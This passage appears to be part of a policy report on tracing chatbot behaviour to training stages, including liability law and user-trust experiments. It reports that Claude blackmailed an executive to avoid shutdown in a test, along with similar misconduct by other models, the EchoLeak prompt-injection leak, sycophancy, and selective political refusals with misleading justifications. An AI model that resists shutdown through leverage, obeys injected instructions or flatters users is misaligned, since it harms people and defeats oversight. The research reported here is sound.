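Anthropic found a behavior that seems to come from pretraining. In a fictional scenario, Claude had access to a company's emails and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in such scenarios and found similar misconduct among them.

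In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the Claude 4 models' behavior. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, or the models might have learned it from training meant to improve their abilities. Alternatively, the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining. The researchers concluded that the third explanation was largely right.

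Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools such as email. In the test, the model may have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it in the way similar stories in its pretraining data continue. In a similar scenario, the AI misbehaved much more often when the researchers gave it a name other than Claude. This suggests that post-training had improved the character called Claude but had less effect on how the model portrayed other AIs.

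The researchers also tried to change what the model had learned about AI before post-training. They trained a base model on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chats, and it misbehaved less than a model trained only on the chats. With a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not written with blackmail in mind, so the model had not simply memorized the right answer to the test.

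Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, so post-training could fix most of the problem.

Anthropic described the cause more confidently in a post on X. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying it believes the original source of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The company added that its post-training at the time made the behavior neither worse nor better.

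The experiments support this only indirectly, because good stories could reduce blackmail even if bad stories had not caused it. A more direct test would remove the bad stories and repeat the pretraining. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues came close to this with much smaller models, and it reduced misaligned choices. The two studies make the pretraining explanation fairly convincing, though they don't show that science fiction in particular was the cause.

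The evidence against the other two explanations is uneven. Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a smaller model further reinforcement learning, using only tasks aimed at harmless behavior. The models' behavior improved, even without the special documents. This is reasonable evidence that safety training did not cause the blackmail, but weak evidence about whether training for other abilities did.

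A training-stage signal would have come closer to the answer here than in the other incidents. If the base model had made similar threats when given the same emails, Anthropic would have had an early reason to suspect pretraining. But a notice reading "mainly pretraining" would have left out that post-training lacked the right examples, which was half of the explanation. No log or search could find the influence of examples that didn't exist. Anthropic might have found the gap sooner by comparing how fine-tuning changed the model's behavior in many chats and in many tasks that involved tools.

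### Refusals to criticize restrictive governments

Outsiders can find a pattern of refusals without being able to explain it. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six developers. Its prompts included requests for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, actively punish criticism of the authorities, while the other five, including Chile and the United Kingdom, do not.

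The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) draws on 13,524 responses to all the prompts. The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive governments and 14% of those about the other governments. When the Board asked for opinions on these governments, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. Some of the report's figures for individual models contradict each other, so the combined rates are safer to use.

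The Board turned off the cloud services' additional content filters, used the same short system prompt throughout, and sent every request in English from Australia. The difference between countries therefore most likely came from the models themselves, rather than from a cloud provider's filter, a deployer's instruction or the user's location.

The Board says it cannot determine the cause. It suggests that weak associations in the training data may explain some of the differences, while more consistent behavior probably comes from post-training. The second suggestion is a guess, since some base models also refuse certain requests very consistently.

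The models' own explanations did not help identify the source of their behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticizing Saudi Arabia's crown prince and said it couldn't make one about any specific political leader. It then made all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro said it could not violate Thailand's laws against insulting the king, although the request came from Australia. It may have learned to follow such laws, or to avoid endangering protesters and cited the law as a justification.

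The models mentioned danger in other answers too. When they said there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the other governments. Taiwan's refusal rate also fits poorly with the idea that the models were simply applying local laws, because it was the fifth highest of the ten places even though Taiwan protects political speech.

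Another study gives some support to a pretraining explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers sent four models 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. The models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favorably in the main local language than in English. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the researchers linked this to training text that governments had influenced, but found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. This study compared how favorably models described countries in different languages, while the Oversight Board measured refusals in English, so the two patterns could have different causes.

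The Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and to name the country involved. A company could do this reliably if it had written a rule or installed a filter at a government's request, but it would have nothing to log if the model had learned a country's restrictions from ordinary text. Users might then take the absence of a notice as proof that no government had influenced the answer.

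Comparing training stages could be very useful here. A developer could send the same requests to its base model and its post-training checkpoints to see when the difference between countries first appeared. If the base model already treated Thailand's king differently from Britain's, the developer would have a reason to examine the pretraining data. The result would apply only to the overall pattern of refusals and would not explain any single one.

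### What the searches compared

An increase in a rare behavior is easy to overlook. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contained a goblin before GPT-5.1, and that the rate then rose by 175%. OpenAI would have needed nearly 10,000 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a standard statistical test. By the same calculation, about 70 answers from each group would be enough to detect the difference between refusal rates of 14% and 34%. The Oversight Board needed many more than 70 because answers from the same model tend to resemble each other.

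Developers first compared versions to find out when a behavior began, or compared settings to find out where it was concentrated. These comparisons depended on records of individual answers. OpenAI could not have connected the goblins with the "Nerdy" personality if it had stored the answers without the personality setting. A component record can therefore be useful to a developer even when the user learns very little from it.

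Such comparisons can still mislead, because versions often differ in several ways. The best evidence came from changing one possible cause and testing again. xAI could do this quickly because it only had to edit instructions, and it named the responsible lines within four days. Anthropic had to train many experimental models. OpenAI first noticed the goblins in November but did not retire the personality until March.

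The companies also had reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Blaming an employee or old code is less embarrassing for xAI than admitting that Grok's training made it likely to praise Hitler. Outsiders could test the effect of the published prompts but could not check the claims about code or rewards.

### What investigators would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the information an outside investigator would need after an AI agent, a system that can act through tools, has caused harm. AI incident databases rely mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely include this information. For example, one database attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks to "distributional bias", but the entry did not show whether the developer's instructions to the people who rated answers had contributed.

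Their list starts with activity logs, which would contain the system prompt, the user's messages, any outside text, the model's reasoning and actions, and the inputs and outputs of filters and other software. Investigators would also need the exact version of the model, the settings that affect its choice of words, and a log of changes to the training data, feedback and training methods. For each tool, they would need its version, what the agent tried to do with it, what it returned and any errors.

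Serious cases might also require access to the model's internals, in the same version and software environment as during the incident. To test an explanation based on training, an investigator would also need the previous release, the base model and the checkpoints between them.

Ezell and colleagues apply the list to EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information. To explain such a leak, investigators would need the email, the prompts and outputs that followed it, the model's reasoning, and a record of changes to Microsoft's defenses. An estimate of pretraining's contribution would hardly help them decide whether the defenses now work.

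For the incidents described here, it would make sense to collect the evidence in roughly this order:

| Evidence | What it could have helped to explain |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and time | Which answers came from the flattering version of GPT-4o |
| All the text the model received | Why Grok brought up South Africa in answers about baseball |
| Records of tools, filters and routing | Where Grok 4 found the name "MechaHitler" |
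| The model's written reasoning | Why Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions |
| Log of changes to training data and rewards | Which reward favored goblins |
| Previous releases, base model and checkpoints | When a model began to treat governments differently |
| Training-stage estimate | Whether blackmail was mainly a habit from pretraining |

A training-stage estimate belongs near the end of an investigation because it takes more work than reading a log, its result depends on the chosen definition, and it is unnecessary if an instruction or a filter explains the behavior. It is more useful when the logs show nothing unusual, as they would have for the blackmail and probably for many of the political refusals. Even then, an investigator would learn more from the checkpoints than from a score the developer calculated, because the investigator could repeat the test with other prompts.

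Developers would have to keep all this long enough for someone to use it. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for an initial period, extending that period if an investigation begins, and using redacted versions for ordinary incident reports. They give the example of Anthropic, which has a default retention period of 30 days and keeps data for up to two years when it detects a violation of its policies. Thirty days would have been enough for the Grok incidents and the GPT-4o update, but not for the goblin case, because the answers from November would have been deleted by the time OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March.

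## How courts and regulators could use a provenance record

People often sue long after the answer that harmed them. Under the European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person has three years to start a case, counted from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. A developer that deletes its logs after 30 days may have little evidence left by then. The source of an answer could decide some claims, though it is irrelevant to others.

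### Defective products

The directive imposes strict liability, so a manufacturer has to pay for the damage its defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. Software counts as a product, and a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect, regardless of how the danger got into it.

Suppose a health chatbot recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller and a customer ends up in the hospital. The customer has the same claim whether the model learned the dose from a web page in pretraining, learned it from a badly written example dialogue, or picked the wrong one of two likely numbers.

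A component record could still help determine which law applies. The directive covers only products that first reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026, so the customer might need to prove which version of the chatbot gave the answer and when the company released it. Each member state must also pass its own law to put the directive into effect. Five days before the December 9 deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

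The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" would rarely cause any of these, though it might if the user had asked how to stop heavy bleeding. A court also has to consider whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so. If a company sold a safety filter and the filter let a dangerous answer through, the filter's log entry would be direct evidence of that failure.

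American courts first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida heard a case over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. The judge treated the app as a product for his mother's claims about defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks and characters with human mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it.

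This distinction between design and ideas doesn't match the one between pretraining and post-training. A character's nervous stutter could come from novels in the pretraining text, from example dialogues or from a user's description of the character. The court counted such mannerisms as design without asking where they came from. But if a company later argued that one harmful sentence was merely an idea, a family that could produce the reward or prompt that encouraged the sentence would have a good answer.

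The ruling came early in the case, when the judge had to accept the mother's allegations as true. The following January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the parties had agreed in principle to settle. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. So no jury decided whether the design was defective.

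In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, a teenager's family claims that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. A log of which filters checked each answer, and what they found, could support or refute that allegation, but an estimate of pretraining's influence could not.

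The case is now one of a group before a single court in San Francisco, listed in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review reports that the plaintiffs object to ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" and to what they call rushed safety testing. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of them, describes the lawsuits in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o. That name covers several versions, and the especially flattering one was available for only a few days in April 2025. A family would need to know the exact version to tell whether OpenAI's published account of the April update applied to their case.

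States have also begun to sue OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight attorneys general sued on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. To prove it, they have to compare what the company promised with what ChatGPT did, and the stage of training responsible hardly matters.

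### What a developer could have foreseen

A negligence claim requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In *Garcia*, the judge found that releasing the app could create a legal duty because the risk was foreseeable and the companies were able to control it. The complaint cited concerns among Google employees that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words.

A court has to consider what the developer knew before the release and what it could have changed. An estimate, made two years later, of which training stage produced an answer is weak evidence of either. Saying that harmful advice came from one of billions of web pages that nobody at the company had read would be a poor defense if the developer's own tests had already shown the model giving similar advice. Evidence that post-training caused the advice wouldn't prove carelessness, since training can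 have effects that nobody expected, such as the hostile answers models gave after being trained on insecure code.

Dated test results, staff complaints and notes on why the company added a dataset would be more useful. In a case about the flattering version of GPT-4o, a court would probably learn more from the expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off than from any score.

The user's actions may also have been hard to foresee. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff in such a case would want to know whether a filter flagged the conversations and whether anyone saw the flag. Courts can order a company to hand over such records if they exist. In April 2026, a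 California judge gave OpenAI a few days to supply an alleged stalker's chat logs to the lawyers of the woman who was suing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

### False statements about people

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, pasted parts of a legal complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT said it couldn't open links, but after several more attempts it produced a summary that falsely said the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025.

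Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out the Georgia court's three reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, let alone that it knew the statement was false or likely to be false, as a public figure must prove. He also admitted that the statement had done him no damage.

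OpenAI's training counted in its favor. The company's expert testified that it led the industry in reducing false answers, and Walters offered nothing to contradict this. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns against reading too much into such a weak case. He also points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

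The court didn't need to know which training stage had produced the accusation. It would have helped Riehl more to know that the software had retrieved no document for the second summary. The software could reliably log that fact, which would fit in a short notice.

Retrieved documents matter even more when a search engine writes the answer. Google's AI Overviews combine material from several web pages. In a case about two companies that the overviews had linked to fraud, a Munich court rejected the view that Google could blame those pages for a false statement. PPC Land reports that the court found Google had organized the material in a way that no single source had and had presented an independent answer, not a list of search results. Google plans to appeal.

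In the United States, the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google over an overview that falsely said Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, customers canceled contracts. The complaint alleges that the cited sources did not support the statement, and a saved copy of those pages would settle whether they did. If none of the pages contained the statement, it would make little difference to Wolf River whether the model got it from pretraining or post-training.

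### Rules that depend on intention

The training stage could matter much more if someone claims that a developer deliberately taught a model to say something. The activist Robert Starbuck alleges that Google built bias against him into its AI model, and in July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss his lawsuit (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). According to Claims Journal (2026), Starbuck says he got the allegation from the chatbot, and the judge would not rule out the allegation at an early stage of the case.

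A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, as Grok's story about weakened "woke filters" showed. But Starbuck's allegation is unusually easy to investigate because his name is rare enough to search for. An expert could look for it in the fine-tuning dialogues, the preference data and any system prompts, then test the model's checkpoints to find when the false statements first appeared. If Google's staff had written dialogues that criticized him, that would be strong evidence of intent. If the statements had already appeared in the base model and the later data never mentioned him, the allegation would look much weaker, though someone could still have selected the pretraining text with him in mind.

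Intention can also help a defendant. The companies in *Garcia* argued that the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects speech, covered the chatbot's words. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida was not prepared to agree at that stage. It relied on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in an earlier case about whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to a language model. By this reasoning, a developer that deliberately trained a political opinion into its model would have a better free-speech argument than one whose model had picked up the opinion from web pages. But evidence of deliberate training could hurt the first developer in a case like Starbuck's.

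The US government has made intention part of its purchasing rules. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models whose developers do not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in their answers. The order exempts judgments that the user asked for or can readily see. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to collect documents such as model cards, which describe a model and its tests, without demanding the weights.

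A vendor could probably meet the exception by showing users a system prompt that contained a political instruction. For behavior that came from training, a provenance score would help little, because knowing which stage produced the behavior doesn't show what the vendor intended. An agency that took the rule seriously would need the vendor's written reasons for choosing its data and rewards, which the usual documents may not include.

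The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would make a developer liable for unintended harm its model caused to outsiders. A developer could no longer escape liability by showing that a behavior was an accident of pretraining. The developer's intention would matter less to the victim's claim, much as it does under the EU directive.

### Which firm pays

A chatbot often combines the work of several firms. The directive lets the injured person claim the full loss from any firm liable for it, and that firm can then try to recover some of the money from the others. A contract between the firms can't reduce what the injured person receives.

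Suppose a pharmacy chain fine-tunes a developer's model on 5,000 chats in which its staff answered customers briefly. It adds a system prompt limiting answers to 50 words and releases the chatbot under its own name. A customer with kidney disease asks about ibuprofen. The chatbot recommends a normal dose without mentioning that the drug can be dangerous for such patients, and the customer suffers kidney damage that costs €200,000. The developer says the pharmacy's fine-tuning removed the warning, while the pharmacy says the model was never safe.

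The customer doesn't have to settle this argument. The pharmacy counts as a manufacturer because it presents the chatbot as its own, so it can owe the full €200,000 even if the fault lay in the developer's model. The developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

To divide the loss between them, an expert could send the customer's question to four versions of the system, 200 times each, and count the answers without a warning. The results might look like this:

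| Model | Without the pharmacy's prompt | With the pharmacy's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's original model | 4% | 6% |
| The pharmacy's fine-tuned model | 10% | 60% |

With 200 runs, the 60% is accurate to within about 7 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. The fine-tuning and the prompt did little harm separately but a lot together, and the pharmacy chose both. If the firms split the loss in proportion to the percentage points, the developer's share would be 4/60 of the total, or about €13,000.

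The pharmacy might respond by fine-tuning a competitor's model on the same chats, testing it with the same prompt, and finding that the warning was missing only 15% of the time. It would then argue that 45 of the 60 points came from a weakness in the developer's model, which let ordinary fine-tuning undo its safety training. By that calculation, the developer would owe €150,000.

Both calculations are correct. The first measures what would have happened if the pharmacy had not fine-tuned the model, and the second what would have happened if the developer had made a model that held up better under fine-tuning. A judge would have to decide which firm should have prevented the problem, and what the developer told its customers may matter more than the percentages. The pharmacy would have a weak case if the developer had warned customers to test medical answers after fine-tuning, but the developer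 would have a weak case if it had advertised that its safety training survives fine-tuning.

The directive gives each kind of firm a possible defense, but neither fits a language model well. A component's maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions, but in the example the defect came from an interaction between the model and the pharmacy's changes. A firm that modifies someone else's product can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part it did not affect. This makes sense for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but fine-tuning may change every weight in a model, or keep the existing weights and add a few new ones that alter its behavior on every subject, so it is hard to say which part is unaffected.

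It may also matter where the pharmacy did the fine-tuning. If it used the developer's online service, the developer probably agreed to the modification. That would put the modification within what the directive calls the manufacturer's control, and the developer could not then escape liability just by proving that a substantial modification created the defect after the model went on sale.

An estimate that separated pretraining from post-training would add almost nothing to this dispute, because the same developer did both. It would be more useful if one company had pretrained the model and another had turned it into an assistant. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a university had given away the base model this way, the pharmacy couldn't use the directive to recover money from the university, even if pretraining caused the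 whole problem.

In *Garcia*, Google faced a similar argument about components. The judge let the claim continue because the complaint alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", that Google's cloud computers were necessary to run the chatbot, and that the model made the app defective. Alleging that Character.AI used technology similar to Google's published research was not enough alone. A record of where each version of the weights came from could easily have confirmed or ruled out the allegation that the model was originally built at Google.

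European lawmakers disagree about whether these rules are enough. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left in assigning responsibility among the firms that build and use a system. Some members of the European Parliament want new rules, but even the centrist parties are divided, as *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October.

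### Getting the evidence

The customer in the example has no access to the model, the chats or the prompt. Under the European Union's directive, a claimant who has presented enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. So a developer with a very long log could have to explain it to a judge instead of just handing it over.

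If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

The second presumption could make training-stage evidence matter more to the developer than to the injured person. The injured person might never have to explain how a model with billions of weights came to give a dangerous answer, but the developer might have to do so to rebut the presumption. The developer would then have a reason to keep the checkpoints and develop better ways to compare them.

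However, the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. The consequences are less clear if the developer never recorded which filter acted, or deleted the entry before anyone complained. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The preamble to the product liability directive says a court can presume a product is defective if it lacks legally required logging.

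These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), a regulation adopted in 2026 moved the deadline for standalone high-risk systems back by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI was not postponed and has applied since August. Even when the logging rules take effect, most general chatbots would fall outside them. The six-month period for keeping logs is also much shorter than the three years an injured person has to sue. And because the rules concern events during a system's operation, a provider could follow them fully without keeping a base model.

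### Would a court accept the measurement?

In US federal courts, expert evidence must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. Judges commonly consider whether a method can be tested, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether other experts have reviewed and accepted it.

A component log should be fairly easy to defend in court. If it records that a certain classifier returned "cyber" at 3:14 p.m., an engineer can explain how the software creates the entry and test it with known cases. The other side might question whether someone altered the log, but courts already deal with that problem in bank and telephone records.

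The four-way test of the pharmacy's chatbot also has a good chance. Another expert could repeat it with the same models and prompts and calculate its margin of error. The main dispute would be about what the test leaves out, such as earlier messages in the conversation or a different version of the model. The firms could reduce such disputes by agreeing on the prompts, the number of runs and what counts as a missing warning before anyone saw the results.

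A percentage for the influence of pretraining would face much more serious objections. TuCo has no known error rate for identifying the main source of an answer, because there is no agreed set of correct attributions to check it against. Running the same software twice would give the same score, but a second expert using another reasonable definition of influence might report a very different score.

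Who ran the measurement also matters. A developer could submit its own software's output, such as "92% pretraining", without calling an expert. Under the US judiciary's proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, courts would have to hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments, but a comparison of two language models is much more complex than a thermometer reading.

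Starbuck would have trouble meeting the same standard if he offered the chatbot's explanation as proof of what Google had done. The hearsay rule might not exclude the explanation, because that rule covers statements by people. But he would have to show that the model could reliably report how Google had trained it, and current research provides little evidence of that. The explanation may still give him a reason to request the training data.

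A neutral expert could run the test on the developer's own computers to protect the weights. If the expert's method failed on small models whose training is fully known, a court would have good reason to ignore its results for a commercial model.

### Reasons to shift blame or keep no record

A developer that calculates its own training-stage signal can influence the result in many ways without falsifying anything. It can choose the definition, the prompt for the base model and the threshold for using the word "mainly" in a notice. Changing the prompt alone can change the result, as in the example of the invented refusal.

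The explanation of an answer's origin that best suits a developer depends on the lawsuit. In a defamation case like Walters's, the developer benefits from emphasizing how much post-training it did to prevent mistakes. In a design defect case, it might prefer to attribute a harmful answer to text from the internet. When a business customer has fine-tuned the model, the developer would rather emphasize the customer's changes. If it had to record one method for tracing answers in advance and use it in every case, it couldn't choose the explanation afterward.

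Parallel lawsuits make such choices riskier. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and both a state case and a federal case concern his use of ChatGPT. In April 2026, a judge allowed the federal case to continue alongside the state case, Daily Journal (2026) reported. A company that explained the same conversations differently in two courts could expect the plaintiffs' lawyers to compare its explanations.

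Keeping no record can be safer for a developer than keeping a misleading one. A log that shows 400 warnings about one user helps prevent harm, but it also helps a plaintiff prove that the company should have known. A small developer without such a log might look less negligent than a careful competitor. The directive's presumptions make it less attractive to keep no records in Europe, and a legal duty to keep certain records would remove much of the advantage. A narrow duty to log the model version, prompts and filter results seems reasonable, because companies can do this cheaply and courts can check it. Requiring companies to publish training-stage percentages would mostly encourage them to choose a formula that makes them look good.

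Because the *Walters* ruling gave weight to OpenAI's warnings, a developer might attach "based mainly on general web text" to nearly every answer to try to avoid responsibility for mistakes. Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat lawsuits of this kind, there will be no more of them. The Munich ruling suggests that courts elsewhere may give disclaimers less weight. Users would also learn nothing about a particular answer from a notice that appears on every answer.

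### Existing duties to explain a decision

Banks and social media companies already have to give reasons for individual decisions, and those rules offer some guidance on how a similar duty for chatbots might work.

An American lender that refuses someone credit has to give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The reasons have to be factors the lender actually considered, even if their connection to the applicant's ability to repay isn't obvious.

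For credit scores, the official commentary on the rule accepts more than one way to select the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed, or with the average among all applicants. In an invented example, the two methods lead to different explanations:

| Factor | The applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
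|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 35 |
| Payment history | 15 | 25 | 24 |
| Existing debts | 10 | 15 | 18 |

The applicant lost the most points on payment history compared with people who just passed, but on income compared with everyone, so the lender could truthfully give either as the main reason. The same difficulty arises with a chatbot's training stages, but in credit scoring every factor has a known number of points. An applicant who learns that payment history was the problem can also try to improve it, whereas nobody can respond to a chatbot's refusal by changing its pretraining.

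The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain why they removed a post or restricted an account. The explanation must include the law or company rule involved, the facts behind the decision, and how to challenge it. The platform must also disclose whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision. This disclosure is close to a component record, since it identifies the kind of process used but doesn't describe how a classifier learned to recognize a forbidden post.

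Larger platforms also send these explanations to a public database, so researchers can compare them. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that the platforms only partly followed the required format and that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent. X's data had the most inconsistencies. Some of the problems arose because the form did not suit everything the platforms had to report.

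These were mostly simple facts, such as what the platform had restricted and whether a machine had made the decision. A regulator that wanted similar notices for chatbots could start with the same kind of fact, for example whether a filter, a deployer's instruction or a government demand had blocked the answer. It could then send test requests with known outcomes and fine companies whose notices were wrong. It couldn't check a notice that attributed 70% of an answer to pretraining this way, because it would have no correct figure for comparison.

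## Experiments on how people read labels, reasons and refusals

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a notice even if a regulator has confirmed that it is true. If a chatbot marked an answer "mainly from post-training", one user might conclude that the company censored it, and another that someone at the company checked it. Users might take "mainly from pretraining" to mean that the answer is the model's true or neutral opinion, and "30% pretraining" to mean that it has a 30% chance of being right. If only some answers had a notice, users might assume that nothing had interfered with the others.

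These misreadings are predictions, because no published experiment appears to have shown people an estimate of which training stage shaped an answer. But researchers have tested confidence scores, citations, labels on AI-written text and different ways of refusing, and their results make some of the misreadings seem more likely than others.

### A percentage next to an answer

The closest experiment concerns confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons together with wording such as "Plant experts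 agree".

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.77 when the chatbot expressed high confidence and 3.62 when it expressed low confidence. It was also 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The researchers had varied confidence independently of whether the answer was right, so an uninformative label affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. Both effects were small, and the type of indicator had no detectable effect on trust once participants learned whether the answer was right.

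Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight chatbot users about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact, yet participants in the experiment trusted percentages least. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is.

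A notice reading "30% pretraining" would probably be harder to understand than a confidence score, which is at least meant to reflect correctness. A training-stage score divides influence among the stages of training. A user who read 30% as the chance that the answer is right would be mistaken, because TuCo, for example, gives the same score to a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt.

### Signs that someone has checked

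One interviewee thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had "double-checked" its answer, so there was no need to check it again. The label "post-training" could give the same impression, especially if the notice explained that people had rated the model's answers. Those people rated examples during training, and nobody looked at the new answer before the user saw it. The ratings may also have rewarded something other than accuracy, as they probably did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

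Experiments on citations suggest that people trust an answer more when it has citations, usually without checking them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. Some participants got links taken at random from other people's questions. According to the paper's summary, trust rose even with random links, but in its regression they removed about two-thirds of the gain from citations, 0.27 of 0.39 points. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them.

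Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, used a larger, representative sample of 4,927 American adults and found that invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones. The two results may differ because people can more easily spot a link about an unrelated subject than a broken link with a plausible address. Li and Aral also tested colored highlighting that showed how certain the model was, and it lowered trust whether the certainty was high or low.

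Trust alone doesn't show whether people made better decisions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether Theta was right and whether its answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta.

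| What came with the answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Explanations helped people spot mistakes mainly when they contained a contradiction. For example, one explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Agreement with wrong answers was 69.7% when the explanation had a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not.

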